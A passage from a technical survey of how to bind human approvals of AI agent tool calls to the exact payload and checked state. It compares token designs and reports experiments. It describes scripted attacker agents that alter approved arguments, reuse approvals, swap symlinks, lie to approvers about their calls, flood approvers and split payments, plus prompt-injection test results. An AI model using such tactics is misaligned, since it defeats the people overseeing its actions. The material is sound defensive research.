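*Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a further problem. Even if the executor runs exactly the approved call, the tool may trigger other actions that the approval record doesn't mention and a digest of the call doesn't cover. For instance, installing a package may also run a script that came with it.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets a demanding standard for how much the validator should resolve before it hashes. Under this standard, authorization covers the effect as the receiving system will interpret it, including the default values it will apply, the account it will run under, the version of the policy in force and a trusted snapshot of the system. Patches, database queries and shell commands count as effects rather than as plain text, because the receiving system will act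 on them. The binding only ensures that the effect that runs is the one that was authorized, so someone still has to judge whether that effect is acceptable.

ASU does less. It makes file paths absolute, converts email addresses to lower case, treats a shell command as a list of separate arguments and denies calls with unknown arguments. It follows symbolic links only if the executor runs on the same machine as the gateway, which is sensible because the links may differ on another machine.

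A reasonable working rule is to resolve everything the executor would otherwise look up, and then make the executor use the resolved values. Hashing `2.4.1` doesn't help if the executor still fetches the latest version. Simplifying the call carries the same risk. ASU reduces web addresses to the scheme, host, port and path, so two addresses that differ only after the question mark get the same digest. That should be safe in a gateway that runs its stored, reduced copy, but an executor that compared the reduced form and then opened the original address could open a page nobody had approved.

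Resolving also freezes a value that may change for a good reason before the call runs. For example, version 2.4.2 might fix a security hole in 2.4.1. If the payload contains the vendor's account number from noon and the vendor closed that account at 12:02, the executor will pay into a closed account. Some facts, such as the balance, can't go into the payload, because the payment draws on whatever is in the account when it runs.

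### What existing tokens bind

Published designs differ widely in what the signature covers, and several that are meant to control an agent's actions leave out the tool call's arguments.

Goswami's Agentic JWT mostly identifies the agent. The token contains a SHA-256 checksum of the agent's system prompt, tools and model settings. It also contains the current step of a registered workflow and separate hashes of the completed steps and the chain of agents that delegated the task. It should last about five minutes. The system receiving the token can tell if someone changed the agent's prompt after registration or skipped a required approval step. But the token contains no tool arguments, so a token for the payment step is equally valid for a payment of 400 or 4,000. The checksum doesn't help against prompt injection either, because injected text arrives as data and leaves the system prompt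 and tools unchanged. The draft, an individual proposal for an internet standard, expired in July 2026.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that ties each token to a type of action. The token names the agent, the session, an action such as "write", a resource such as "bank_account/transfers", a declared purpose and a number of permitted calls. The sample banking policy allows one call within 30 seconds. Before issuing a token, AgentCap checks where the call's arguments came from. It rejects a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read. The sample policy applies this test to the recipient but not to the amount.

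The token's listed fields include no hash of the arguments, so the gateway that verifies the token can't tell from it whether the arguments have changed since approval. This may matter less because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that the software carrying the call between checks can be trusted, but it would matter if an agent or a compromised relay could alter the call there. In their tests on two collections of prompt injection attacks, with 949 and 1,054 attacked cases, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate to zero for agents running on GPT-5.4. Each test was run only once, and prompt injection corrupts a call before approval, so the results provide little evidence about whether AgentCap prevents a call from being altered afterwards.

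The sample policy also requires the agent to hold a valid token for `get_balance` before it can send money. That token shows only that the agent had permission to read the balance, not that the balance was high enough.

Chio, a Rust software package, comes closest to implementing the part of an execution token that ties it to a call's payload. Its "execution nonce" is a small signed token containing a single-use identifier. According to Chio's source code (*execution_nonce.rs*), the signature covers the agent's public key, the permission that authorized the call, the tool server, the tool name, and a SHA-256 hash of the arguments in canonical JSON. The nonce expires after 30 seconds by default.

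Here is how the designs would handle two changes to the invoice payment after approval, going by the token alone:

| Token | What it binds | Lifetime | Amount becomes 4,000 | Balance falls to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic JWT | Agent configuration, workflow step, delegation chain | About 5 minutes | Not detected | Not detected |
| AgentCap | Agent, session, action, resource, purpose, number of calls | 30 seconds in the sample policy | Not detected | Not detected |
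| Chio nonce | Agent, permission, server, tool, argument hash | 30 seconds by default | Refused | Not detected |
| ASU token | Digest of the normalized call, audience | Short | Refused | Not detected |

### Does the Chio nonce close the gap?

Chio's nonce doesn't refer to the account balance, and the verification code doesn't check the balance either. A payment can therefore go ahead after the balance has changed, although Chio's *Module execution_nonce*, under the heading "TOCTOU fix", claims that the nonce "closes the time-of-check / time-of-use window" between approval and execution. In the invoice example, suppose Chio approves the payment at noon and issues a nonce. Ten seconds later, another payment reduces the balance to 300. Five seconds after that, the tool server checks the nonce. The payment goes ahead because the nonce is 15 seconds old, all five facts match, the signature is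 valid, and the nonce hasn't been used before.

The nonce stops an agent from getting approval for one call and using it for another, or from holding on to an approval for an hour. Cutting the delay from five minutes to 30 seconds makes ordinary drift about nine times less likely, at the rate of change assumed earlier, but the state can still change within those 30 seconds. The tool server also checks expiry when it verifies the nonce, not when the action finishes, so a slow tool that starts at second 29 can take effect well after second 30.

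The claim is too strong even if it refers only to the time between granting a permission and using it. Chio checks permissions rather than account balances, but the verification function doesn't look up whether a permission is still in force. If an administrator withdraws the permission five seconds after approval, the nonce will pass for another 25 seconds unless another part of the system blocks the call.

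To check a nonce, the tool server has to supply the values it expects, including the hash of the arguments. It must compute that hash from the arguments it is about to run, because copying it from the request makes the comparison worthless. Nonces are off by default, and Chio neither issues nor checks them until an operator turns the feature on.

### Attacks with and without binding

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much binding contributes by running the same gateway in nine modes, full ASU and eight others that each leave something out. In full ASU, the user's approval covers one exact call, while in the "unbound" mode the user approves the agent's run or session on a phone but not any particular call.

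The agent in these trials is a script rather than a language model. It acts as if an attacker fully controls it and tries one prepared technique per scenario. The approvers in the scripted trials are also simulated. The main one reads the important fields on the approval screen and misses each kind of discrepancy with a probability the researchers assumed, such as 20% for a change to the part of an email address before the @. The researchers ran each combination of attack and mode 20 times with this approver, and a mock ledger recorded whether the attack worked.

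Four of the attacks take place after the user has approved something:

- The agent replaces the approved arguments.
- It uses an old approval again, so that a payment of 80 dollars goes through twice.
- It stretches a standing permission for "similar" actions to cover a new recipient.
- It swaps a symbolic link, so that an approved path leads somewhere else.

All four succeeded every time against unbound approval and never against ASU. Zero successes in 20 trials would normally be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, but the small sample hardly matters here because a changed argument always gives a different digest. Kodathala and colleagues call the result expected. It is good evidence that their software works as designed, but weaker evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who could try many techniques and adapt.

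The other modes that bind the call also stopped substitution, reuse and the link swap, but they let the changed recipient through 20% of the time. These modes have no standing permissions, so the request appeared as a new approval screen, and the simulated approver missed the change at exactly the rate the simulation assumed. But when the approver sometimes approved without reading, standing permissions raised this attack's success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later uses.

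Binding did not help when the user approved the wrong call. In one mode, the gateway binds the call correctly but shows the user the agent's own description of it. A scripted agent that lied in that description succeeded every time. When the gateway built the approval screen from the call instead, the same attack worked 10% of the time. Kodathala and colleagues also replayed 609 pairs of user and injected tasks from AgentDojo, with the agent lying about its actions. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases with the agent's description and 3% with the gateway's screen, provided the approver compared the screen with the task. When the approver believed the agent's text whenever it appeared, the attack still succeeded in 54% of cases.

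Language models made the same mistake when they acted as approvers. Fifteen models received a request to email a report to the user's boss, with a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 approved it from the agent's description but refused it when they saw the actual recipients. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the descriptions and 98% from the full screen. They also refused 16% of harmless requests on the full screen, mostly because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, that rate would be about 2%.

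Two more attacks got past binding because each call matched its token exactly. Flooding the approver with requests worked every time when the number of requests was unlimited, and 45% to 60% of the time when it was limited. Splitting a 500-dollar payment into ten payments of 50 dollars worked every time unless the policy limited the total amount. The flooding figures depend on how often the simulated approver makes mistakes, so they don't predict how real people would perform.

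Binding stopped four attacks. Only the link swap changed anything outside the call, and ASU could stop it because it had resolved the link before hashing. The scripted scenarios don't include a balance that falls between approval and payment, and the digest that ASU signs doesn't include a balance, so ASU has no approved balance in the digest to compare with the current one.

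## Tying a token to the state that was checked

A payload hash can't stop the invoice payment after the balance has fallen to 300, because the call hasn't changed since the validator approved it. To catch the change in balance, the token needs a second digest, computed from the facts the validator relied on, and the executor has to read those facts again before it pays.

For the invoice, the validator takes the three fields that company policy depends on, adds the identifiers of the invoice and the vendor, and writes them in canonical JSON:

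```
{"balance":900,"invoice":"INV-17","invoice_status":"unpaid","vendor":"V-3","vendor_status":"active"}
```

The SHA-256 digest of this line is the state hash. The validator puts it in the `state_hash` claim and signs it together with `payload_hash`. At 12:04 the executor checks the payload, then reads the record, rebuilds the line from the current values and hashes it. If the balance is now 300, the digests differ and the executor refuses the call.

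The hashed line includes the identifiers because two invoices with the same balance and statuses would otherwise have the same state hash. One signature has to cover both the payload hash and the state hash, or someone could pair the payload from one approval with the state from another. The validator and the executor must also agree in advance which fields go into the line, because an agent that could choose them could leave out the balance.

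Like Chio's nonce, the token in *Approval Laundering* (2026) has no field for state. It contains the responsible person or account, the agent, the session, the tool, a SHA-256 hash of the arguments, a scope and an expiry time.

### OpenPort's two hashes

The OpenPort Protocol, the gateway specification by Zhu and colleagues, defines one hash for what a call would do and another for the state it depends on. The first comes from a step called preflight. Before requesting a risky action, the agent sends the call to the gateway, which works out the likely impact and returns a summary with a digest:

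$$h = H(\mathcal{C}(t, x, I(t,x)))$$

Here $t$ is the tool name, $x$ the arguments, $I(t,x)$ the server's impact summary, $\mathcal{C}$ the canonical JSON encoding and $H$ the hash function. If policy requires a preflight, the server executes the call only if the agent supplies a matching digest. If the model changes 400 to 4,000 when it writes the call a second time, the digest no longer matches and the server refuses the call.

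For the invoice, the summary might be "pays 400 to V-3". That is still accurate at 12:04 even if the balance has changed, so the hash still matches. A summary such as "leaves a balance of 500" does depend on the state, and a server that recomputed it at 12:04 would get a different digest, but this protection would be incidental. An impact summary describes what the call will do rather than why the policy allows it, so it would probably leave out the vendor's status. OpenPort also lets the server reuse the payload and digest from the preflight, in which case it may never check the current state. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this hash doesn't fully address TOCTOU when a human approval takes time.

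For that problem they define an optional "state witness":

$$w = H(\mathcal{C}(W(t,x)))$$

The function $W$ looks up the resource that the call affects and returns a minimal, non-secret snapshot of it. The formula lists only the tool and the arguments, but the result also depends on when the server runs $W$, so the same call can give a different $w$ four minutes later. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the snapshot can contain an ETag (a version tag that web servers attach to a page), a version number, or several version numbers together instead of the resource's fields.

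The gateway can bind $w$ to a draft of the call that is waiting for approval. Once someone approves the draft, the gateway must compute the witness again. If the new witness differs from $w$, the gateway returns an HTTP 409 error with the code `agent.precondition_failed` and must not cause any side effects. The agent should then run a new preflight and get a new approval instead of retrying.

OpenPort also allows the agent to supply the witness hash with its request. This is weaker, because an agent could plan a call, wait ten minutes, and then attach a fresh hash just before acting. The hash would match even though the agent hadn't used that state to plan the call. In an execution token, the signature prevents this swap by binding the approval to the hash taken at the time of approval.

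The state witness is so far only a specification. Zhu and colleagues mark it as future work in the test coverage for OpenPort version 0.1.0, so there are no results on how well it works or how often it would refuse a harmless call.

### How much of the state to hash

OpenPort lets whoever connects the application decide what the snapshot contains. The main options are the whole state, one record's version, everything the agent read, and a selection of fields, called a projection.

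*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) gives exact rules for hashing an entire database. Tables and columns are sorted by name, and rows by primary key. Decimals are rounded to six places, and times are converted to UTC and truncated to the millisecond. Without such rules, a database that returned the same rows in a different order would appear to have changed.

Hashing the whole database detects every relevant change in it, but nearly every irrelevant change would void an approval too. A clerk who corrects another vendor's phone number would void the approval for INV-17. Chen's full state also includes the audit log and the list of outstanding tokens. Issuing a token adds an entry to that list, so a token tied to a hash of the full state taken just before issue would be out of date immediately.

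Many systems give each record a version number that goes up with every write, and a token can be tied to that number. If the invoice record is at version 17 at noon, the validator can hash the record's name and version number, and the executor only has to look up one number later. This also keeps the balance out of the hash. But if a clerk opens the record, the last-viewed time is updated, the version becomes 18, and the executor refuses a payment that is still fine.

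The example also keeps the balance, the vendor's status and the invoice's status in one record. A real accounting system would probably keep them in three records, and the invoice record's version wouldn't change when the account balance did, so the validator would have to hash the versions of all three.

A token can be tied to everything the agent read. Database researchers call the data a transaction has read its read set. The runtime (the software that runs the agent and its tools) can record each item's version when it delivers the item to the agent, and the executor can later refuse the tool call if any of those versions is no longer current.

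This option can catch a problem that the validator's own reading can't. In the earlier example, the agent chose INV-17 only because a more urgent invoice was in dispute, and the dispute ended before validation. The policy for INV-17 doesn't mention the more urgent invoice, but the agent read that invoice, so its new version would void the call without anyone having to know how it affected the agent's choice.

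*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) presents software that collects read sets automatically by logging each agent's web requests for shared data. In Khan's example, several agents are fixing a bug. Two read version 3 of a shared database description, which specifies PostgreSQL, and another then replaces it with version 4, which specifies SQLite. Without a check, the first two save work written for the wrong database and nobody sees an error. S-Bus rejects their work because the log shows they read version 3, and they have to read the description again.

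In a test on planning data pipelines, 590 of 639 saved changes were based on an outdated view when the check was off, and none of 638 were when it was on. This mostly shows that the software works as Khan designed it, since the check rejects exactly those changes. In a separate test with 600 runs, where each agent wrote its own part, the combined output was coherent whether the agents had fresh or stale data, so refusing stale reads didn't measurably improve that work.

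A log of requests also misses some of what an agent relied on. On Khan's main workload, only 26.1% of the references agents made in a single step showed up as requests in that step. Keeping the log for a whole session raised the figure to 99.8%, but the total came from the agents' own reports, which overstated what they had used. A language model judged 32% of the reported uses to be wrong, and a human annotator judged 49% to be wrong. After correcting for this, Khan puts the log's true coverage below 70%.

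Read sets also get lost when one agent hands work to another. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes three failed runs in which a triage agent read a ticket and passed the case on, and then the ticket changed. The system checked an agent's reads only when that agent wrote something, and the triage agent wrote nothing. The same could happen if one agent read INV-17 and told another to pay it. The paying agent would have an empty read set, and so nothing to compare, unless the instruction included the first agent's reads.

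Chen's design puts a read-set hash inside a signed token. Like an insurer, the system quotes a price for the possible loss from each proposed action, reserves that amount from a fixed budget and issues a token. The token's fields include a hash of the action, the maximum price, the policy version, an expiry time and `world_readset_hash`. The executor accepts the token only if the read-set hash still matches the value from the quote. If it doesn't, the system must quote again or fall back on a safe default fixed in advance. For a large payment, that default is a draft for a person to approve.

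Chen gives very detailed rules for hashing a whole state, but the token's definition includes no rule for what belongs in the read set. An implementer would have to decide whether the set covers what the model read, what the pricing software read, or both.

The line of JSON at the start of this section is a **projection** of the invoice record. It leaves out the last-viewed time, so the clerk can open the record without voiding the token. A drop in the balance from 900 to 850 still voids the token, even though 850 covers a payment of 400.

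The designer of a projection may forget something that matters. This one omits V-3's bank details, so only an account number in the payload would protect against an edit to them. The policy can also change. If the company raises its minimum balance at 12:02, none of the three fields will show it. Chen's token and the certificate in *Sovereign Execution Broker* both have a separate field for the policy version, so a refusal shows whether the rules or the facts changed.

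Here is what an executor would do under each option, if the state hash were its only check and the agent had read INV-17 and the disputed invoice but not the bank details:

| Change before payment | Whole state | Version of INV-17's record | Everything the agent read | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk opens the record | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Balance falls to 850 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
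| Balance falls to 300 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The other invoice's dispute ends | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| V-3's bank details change | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| An unrelated vendor's phone number changes | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay |

For actions with a written policy, the best starting point seems to be a projection of the fields in that policy, plus anything that determines where the action takes effect. A read set makes more sense when the model's judgment depended on material that no policy mentions.

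### What the validator saw and what the agent saw

The agent read the invoice record at 11:58, and the validator read it separately at noon. Suppose the balance fell from 5,000 to 900 between the two readings. The agent may have decided to pay early because there was plenty of money. The payment still passes the policy at 900, so the validator signs a hash of the noon record, and the hash matches at 12:04. Every check succeeds, even though the agent based its decision on a balance that was already out of date at noon.

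The state hash in the token shows that the record at 12:04 matches what the validator read. It provides no evidence about what the agent read. To cover that, the runtime can keep a record of the data it gave the agent and pass it along with the call:

1. At 11:58 the runtime delivers the invoice record to the model and stores a copy, or the record's version, where the model can't change it.
2. At noon the validator reads the current record and compares it with what the runtime stored. If they differ in a field that matters, it sends the agent back to read again.
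3. If they agree, the validator signs the state hash.
4. At 12:04 the executor compares the current record with the signed hash.

The comparison now starts at 11:58 instead of noon, so it also covers the planning and submission gaps. Storing only a hash at 11:58 would cause trouble if the validator uses a projection, because which fields matter depends on which tool the model calls, and that isn't known yet. The runtime should keep the values or the version, and work out the projection once there is a call.

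The runtime has to carry this information because models copy it unreliably. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with 3,456 proposals from three small language models. Each proposal included the version of the resource that the model expected to change, and the database applied the change only if that version was current. Unsafe writes followed 4.9% of decisions when the database checked the version the model had written, and none when it checked the version the runtime had recorded while serving the data.

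The failures came from models that wrote a different version number from the one they were given. Phi-4-mini did this in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number correctly and stayed at or below 1.1%. For example, a model might be given version 17 but write 18. If another program then marks the resource as invalid, the resource moves to version 18, and the check passes because of the model's mistake.

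A model is very unlikely to write the correct SHA-256 digest by accident, so using a digest would mostly turn these errors into needless refusals. It still wouldn't be safe to have the model carry the digest, because an attacker-controlled agent that can read the current record can also compute its digest.

Even a perfect record of delivery doesn't show that the model used what it received, because it may have relied on an older copy elsewhere in its context. Liu, Fang and Qian's agents often answered from outdated text even after an alert that the file had changed. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes storing much more for later review, including hashes of the agent's memory and the policy, the model version and the external inputs at each step. An investigator could use such a record to learn what information the agent had, but would still have to infer why it acted.

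### Equality and distance

Comparing two SHA-256 digests shows only whether the states match, not how much they differ. If the balance goes from 900 to 899, the new digest looks as different from the old one as it would if the balance had dropped to 3. An executor that has only the hash therefore can't allow small changes while rejecting large ones.

Rounding the balance before hashing doesn't solve this. Rounding down to the nearest hundred would give 999 and 900 the same digest, but 900 and 899 would still have different ones because they fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

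*Sovereign Execution Broker* allows a tolerance by keeping the evidence itself, $E_{admit}$, in the signed certificate. Before acting, the broker reads the live state $S_{t_2}$ and tests

$$\mathrm{Distance}(\mathrm{Project}(E_{admit}), \mathrm{Project}(S_{t_2})) \le \epsilon_C$$

$\mathrm{Project}$ selects the fields relevant to the action, $\mathrm{Distance}$ measures how much they have changed, and $\epsilon_C$ is the limit policy sets for that action. When the limit is zero, the test is the same as comparing hashes. The broker's reported measurements of sensitivity to drift use only that setting, so they don't show how well a nonzero tolerance works.

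For the invoice, the distance could be the difference between the two balances. With a limit of 100, the broker would decide as follows:

| Balance at noon | Balance at 12:04 | Distance | Broker's decision | At least 400? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 850 | 50 | Pay | Yes |
| 900 | 1,500 | 600 | Refuse | Yes |
| 900 | 300 | 600 | Refuse | No |
| 450 | 380 | 70 | Pay | No |

The last row is the dangerous one. If the noon balance is $b$, the lowest balance the test accepts is $b - \epsilon_C$, so the payment is safe only if

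$$\epsilon_C \le b - 400$$

That allows a limit of 500 when the account holds 900, but only 50 when it holds 450. A single limit for all payments will therefore be too loose for some accounts or needlessly strict for others. The test also blocks payments when the balance rises, which no one would want here. Distance suits facts where movement in either direction is a concern, such as an exchange rate. For a minimum balance, testing the minimum directly is simpler. Statuses have no useful distance, since "active" isn't closer to "suspended" than to "closed".

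Keeping the evidence in the token makes the token larger and exposes the balance to anyone who can read it. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, the companion design, puts only a digest of the evidence, $H(E)$, in its certificate. Its drift check takes the evidence $E$ itself as an input, along with the live state and a threshold, so the broker has to get the evidence from somewhere else. An executor that gets the evidence separately should check that its hash matches the signed digest before relying on the values. This keeps the balance out of the token and still permits a tolerance, but no payment can go through while the evidence store is down.

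### Changes that someone later reverses

Suppose another payment takes the balance from 900 to 300 at 12:01, and a refund brings it back to 900 at 12:03. At 12:04 the projection is the same as at noon, so the state hash matches, although the record's version has gone from 17 to 19. Comparing values can't detect the changes in between. Programmers call this the ABA problem, because the value goes from A to B and back to A.

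This is harmless for the balance, since the company can afford the payment at 12:04. But if someone suspends vendor V-3 for suspected fraud at 12:01 and someone else reactivates it two minutes later, a manager would probably want to know before any money goes out. The same applies if the invoice goes from unpaid to paid and back, which might mean a bank has rejected an earlier payment and a colleague is already dealing with it.

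A version counter catches these reversals, but it also goes up when the clerk only opens the record. One compromise is a separate counter that goes up only when a field in the projection changes. With either counter, every program that writes to the record has to advance it, including maintenance scripts. Restoring a backup can set the counter back, so a new version 18 may have different contents from the version 18 in an older token.

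OpenPort's witness may or may not detect a reversal, because an ETag can be either a hash of the contents or a version number. Developers whose application depends on detecting reversals therefore need to know which kind it uses. Chen's token contains a hash of the read set and a sequence number for the budget, and the executor checks both. If that number goes up with every reservation, as the name `budget_ledger_seq` suggests, approving one agent's call would void the waiting tokens of every other agent that shares its budget.

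### Hashes of guessable values

Anyone who has a plain state hash can quickly find the balance behind it by guessing. If the balance is below $100,000 and recorded to the cent, there are ten million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can try them all in seconds. The two statuses add only a handful of combinations to try with each balance.

Adding random data to the hashed line stops this only if the random data stays out of the token, because otherwise the attacker can include it in each guess. A better method is to use HMAC with a key $K$ that only the validator and the executor hold:

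$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathrm{JCS}(\{\text{jti}, \text{state}\}))$$

Without the token's identifier (`jti`), two tokens issued for the same invoice on the same day would contain the same value if nothing had changed, so a reader could tell that nothing had changed without guessing anything. The disadvantage is that an auditor who has only the validator's public key can verify the signature but can't check the state. Hashing version numbers avoids most of the problem, since a reader who works out that the record was at version 17 learns very little. It also fits OpenPort's requirement that the snapshot contain no secrets.

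### Hashes of old copies

Large databases often keep several copies of their data, called replicas, and send reads to whichever is convenient. Changes can take a moment to reach all of them. Suppose a payment reduces the balance to 300 just before noon, and the validator reads a replica that still has 900. The validator then computes a correct hash of the outdated balance and signs it.

If the executor reads the main copy at 12:04, it finds 300 and refuses, but if it reads a replica that has stopped receiving updates, it finds 900 and pays. The executor can also make the reverse error and refuse a valid call. If the validator reads the main copy and the executor reads a replica that lags behind it, the hashes may differ even though nothing has changed since the approval.

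*Sovereign Execution Broker* lists among its limitations that the cloud services it controls may take time to report a change, so the broker may compare the certificate with outdated state. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* notes a related problem with evidence that is false from the start. Its software can reject unsigned or badly formed evidence, but an attacker who takes over an authorized source can use it to sign false readings, and the certificate will contain a valid digest of them.

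For the payment, the validator and the executor should both read the balance from the main copy. This is slower, and the balance could still change between the executor's reading and the payment.

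## Which changes should void a token

With a state hash, even a drop in the balance from 900 to 850 voids the approval for INV-17, and someone has to approve the payment again. The executor could instead test the safety condition when the call arrives. The payment would then go through without a second approval, but the executor would miss any change that the condition doesn't cover.

Changes fall into three classes. An invalidating change makes the safety condition false, as when the balance drops to 300. A harmless change alters the record but leaves the condition true, as when the balance drops to 850 or a clerk opens the record. An irrelevant change, such as a correction to another vendor's phone number, doesn't touch the record. The class depends on the condition as well as the change. If company policy required a minimum balance of 880, the drop to 850 would be invalidating.

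### Four rules for one invoice

The executor could refuse a tool call after any change to the database, to the invoice's record, or to the projected fields, or only when the safety condition fails.

| Change before payment | Class | Any change anywhere | Any change to the record | Any change to projected fields | Safety condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's phone number changes | Irrelevant | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay |
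| A clerk opens the record | Harmless | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Balance falls to 850 | Harmless | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Balance falls to 300 | Invalidating | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The executor needs to know the condition to test it, so the validator can put the name and version of the policy rule into the token and sign them with the rest of its contents. The agent must not supply the condition, because an attacker who controls the agent could send one that is easier to meet.

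The four rules form a chain. Let $S$ be the state at noon and $S'$ the state at 12:04. $P(u, S)$ is the safety condition for call $u$, $\pi$ picks out the projected fields, $v$ is the record's version and $g$ is a counter for the whole database, with $v'$ and $g'$ their values at 12:04. The condition was true at noon, so

$$P(u,S')\ \text{false} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(S') \neq \pi(S) \;\Rightarrow\; v' \neq v \;\Rightarrow\; g' \neq g$$

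The condition can become false only if a field it reads changes. That change gives the record a new version, which advances the global counter. Voiding the token on any of these changes therefore blocks every call that rechecking the condition would block, along with some calls whose condition still holds. This is true only if the projection includes every field the condition reads, every write to the record advances its version, and the global counter counts all of those writes.

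### ShiftGuard's paired races

Zheng and colleagues compared three of these rules in a test of their software, ShiftGuard, leaving out the one for projected fields. They used sixteen operations on computing infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, promoting a data snapshot, deleting an orphaned file and granting someone a role. Each operation had a clean version and five kinds of fault: an outdated reading, an update that was slow to become visible, a timeout after the write had succeeded, a half-finished write, and a change by another program.

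Every fault came in a dangerous and a harmless variant. For example, before promoting a data snapshot for general use, the agent sees that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet and that its record is at version 1. In the dangerous variant, the validation result then changes to "failed". In the harmless one, only an audit counter changes. The record moves to version 2 in both cases, so a version check can't distinguish them.

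The researchers replayed the same 3,456 proposals from the three small models described earlier under every rule, so any difference in the results came from the rule rather than from variation in the proposals. They also ran controlled races in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, where each write waited until the competing change had been made. They tested each rule on 1,600 invalidating changes, 1,280 harmless ones, 320 irrelevant ones and 320 runs with no change.

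| Rule | Unsafe writes | Harmless or irrelevant changes refused | Operations safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,600 | None | 54.5% |
| Any change anywhere | 0 | 100% | 29.0% |
| Any change to the record | 0 | 80% | 38.1% |
| Safety condition fails | 0 | None | 74.4% |

All three checks prevented every unsafe write, but the two strict ones completed less work safely than using no check. A refusal apparently counted as a safe completion when the desired effect was already in place, which added about 20 percentage points to each check's total. Without that credit, the strict checks would look even worse. The strictest check carried out only the 320 calls during which nothing had changed.

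Replaying the models' own proposals gave similar results. Safe completion was 34.1% with the global check, 41.7% with the version check and 73.3% with the condition. Without a check, 39.3% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Testing the condition took almost no extra time. In the controlled races with harmless changes, the median write took 0.24 milliseconds with the test and 0.23 without it.

Most of the percentages on refusals follow from the design of the test. A change counted as invalidating if it made the declared condition false, so a rule that tests the same condition is always correct. The 80% is the share of harmless changes in the mix, 1,280 out of 1,600. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that giving the check the same condition used to score it overstates how well it would do in practice, and that the balanced mix doesn't show how common each kind of change is.

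### How often harmless changes reach the record

Another experiment in the same database gives a better picture of the drawbacks of a version check, because the competing writers ran freely instead of waiting for a cue. The table shows the results for 16 writers when half of their changes to the record were harmless. Each row covers 400 operations at each delay between reading and writing.

| Rule | Needless refusals, 0.05 s delay | Safely completed, 0.05 s delay | Needless refusals, 0.3 s delay | Safely completed, 0.3 s delay |
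|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change anywhere | 98.0% | 0.2% | 57.2% | 6.0% |
| Any change to the record | 2.2% | 95.8% | 29.2% | 31.0% |
| Safety condition fails | 0% | 99.2% | 0% | 57.8% |

At the shorter delay, another writer changed the same record in fewer than one in ten operations, so the version check did nearly as well as the condition. At the longer delay, another writer changed the record in about three quarters of operations, and the version check completed roughly half as many as the condition did. The global check performed very poorly at both delays because someone had nearly always changed something. Even with a single writer and the shorter delay, it needlessly refused more than 90% of operations.

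A version check saves someone the work of writing a condition, and it may be good enough for a record that rarely changes, such as an invoice that one clerk looks at twice a week. It would not be good enough for the balance of the company's main account, which changes often.

The share of changes that matter also varies widely between systems. *Approved Too Late* (2026) replayed approval decisions after the same delay in five simulated systems that adjust themselves while running. The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases in the most stable system and 48.4% in the least stable, so the age of an approval is a poor guide to whether it still holds.

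*Runtime Control for AI Agents* provides the closest test of projected fields. It compared fingerprinting the whole state with fingerprinting only the facts relevant to the decision. Both versions caught all 15 stale approvals in a library of constructed cases. The whole-state version also voided one approval needlessly in the library and five more in a stress test, while the narrower version voided none needlessly. The cases are few and the designers wrote them, but the result is what the chain predicts when the projection includes everything that matters.

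Strictness about other things can also prevent agents from completing legitimate work. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) tested an authorization protocol that follows an agent's action from approval to final effect. The protocol's strict "exact-manifest" setting reduced agents' completion of legitimate work by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points.

### A refund under a moving limit

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, studied the same choice with a customer refund. An agent proposes to refund 80 pounds under a limit of 100 and waits for approval. Meanwhile, the limit may fall to 90, which still permits the refund, or to 50, which doesn't, or another worker may issue the refund first. Each of these changes advances a version number. They call any such change a version conflict, and call it a decision conflict only if it removes the justification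 for the action.

Their system, ATR, treats a new version as a reason to look again rather than a reason to refuse. It stores the conditions behind each pending action and rechecks the ones that a change could affect. There are four possible outcomes:

- Keep the action, if every condition still holds.
- Refresh a detail that played no part in the decision, such as the customer's display name.
- Send the agent back to plan again, for example because someone has corrected the record and the product wasn't defective after all.
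- Block the action, because a condition on safety, authority or an irreversible effect is false or because the system can't verify it.

If the executor returns only yes or no, the agent can't tell whether to stop or propose a new payment. It should stop if the vendor is suspended, but propose a new payment if the invoice amount has been corrected from 400 to 380. The executor also shouldn't pay if it can't reach the accounts database, because it can't confirm that the balance is sufficient.

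In 210,000 test runs, a rule that discarded the plan after any version change stopped every unsafe action, but it also discarded all 84,000 plans that were still valid. ATR kept those 84,000 and released nothing unsafe. The runs repeated only 15 cases. The developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, and the test used no language model, so the result shows only that the software applies its rules correctly.

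Looking up only the affected conditions also saves time when an action depends on many readings. With 4,093 recorded readings, ATR checked a change in 9.3 microseconds, compared with 2,595.9 microseconds for a full scan. For an invoice with three relevant fields, the check would be hardly any faster.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

A condition check catches only changes that make the condition false. If someone edits V-3's bank details, the invoice's condition is still true, so the executor pays into the new account. A check on the version of the vendor's record would refuse the payment, even if nobody thought of bank details when writing the policy.

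Zheng and colleagues measured this weakness by damaging the conditions on purpose. Here is how many of the 1,600 invalidating changes then led to unsafe writes:

| Defect in the condition | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| No integrity clause | 0% |
| No test for work already done | 10.0% |
| No test of the resource's status | 16.2% |
| No test of the current policy | 20.0% |
| Tests an outdated copy of the policy | 20.0% |
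| Wrong scope | 36.2% |
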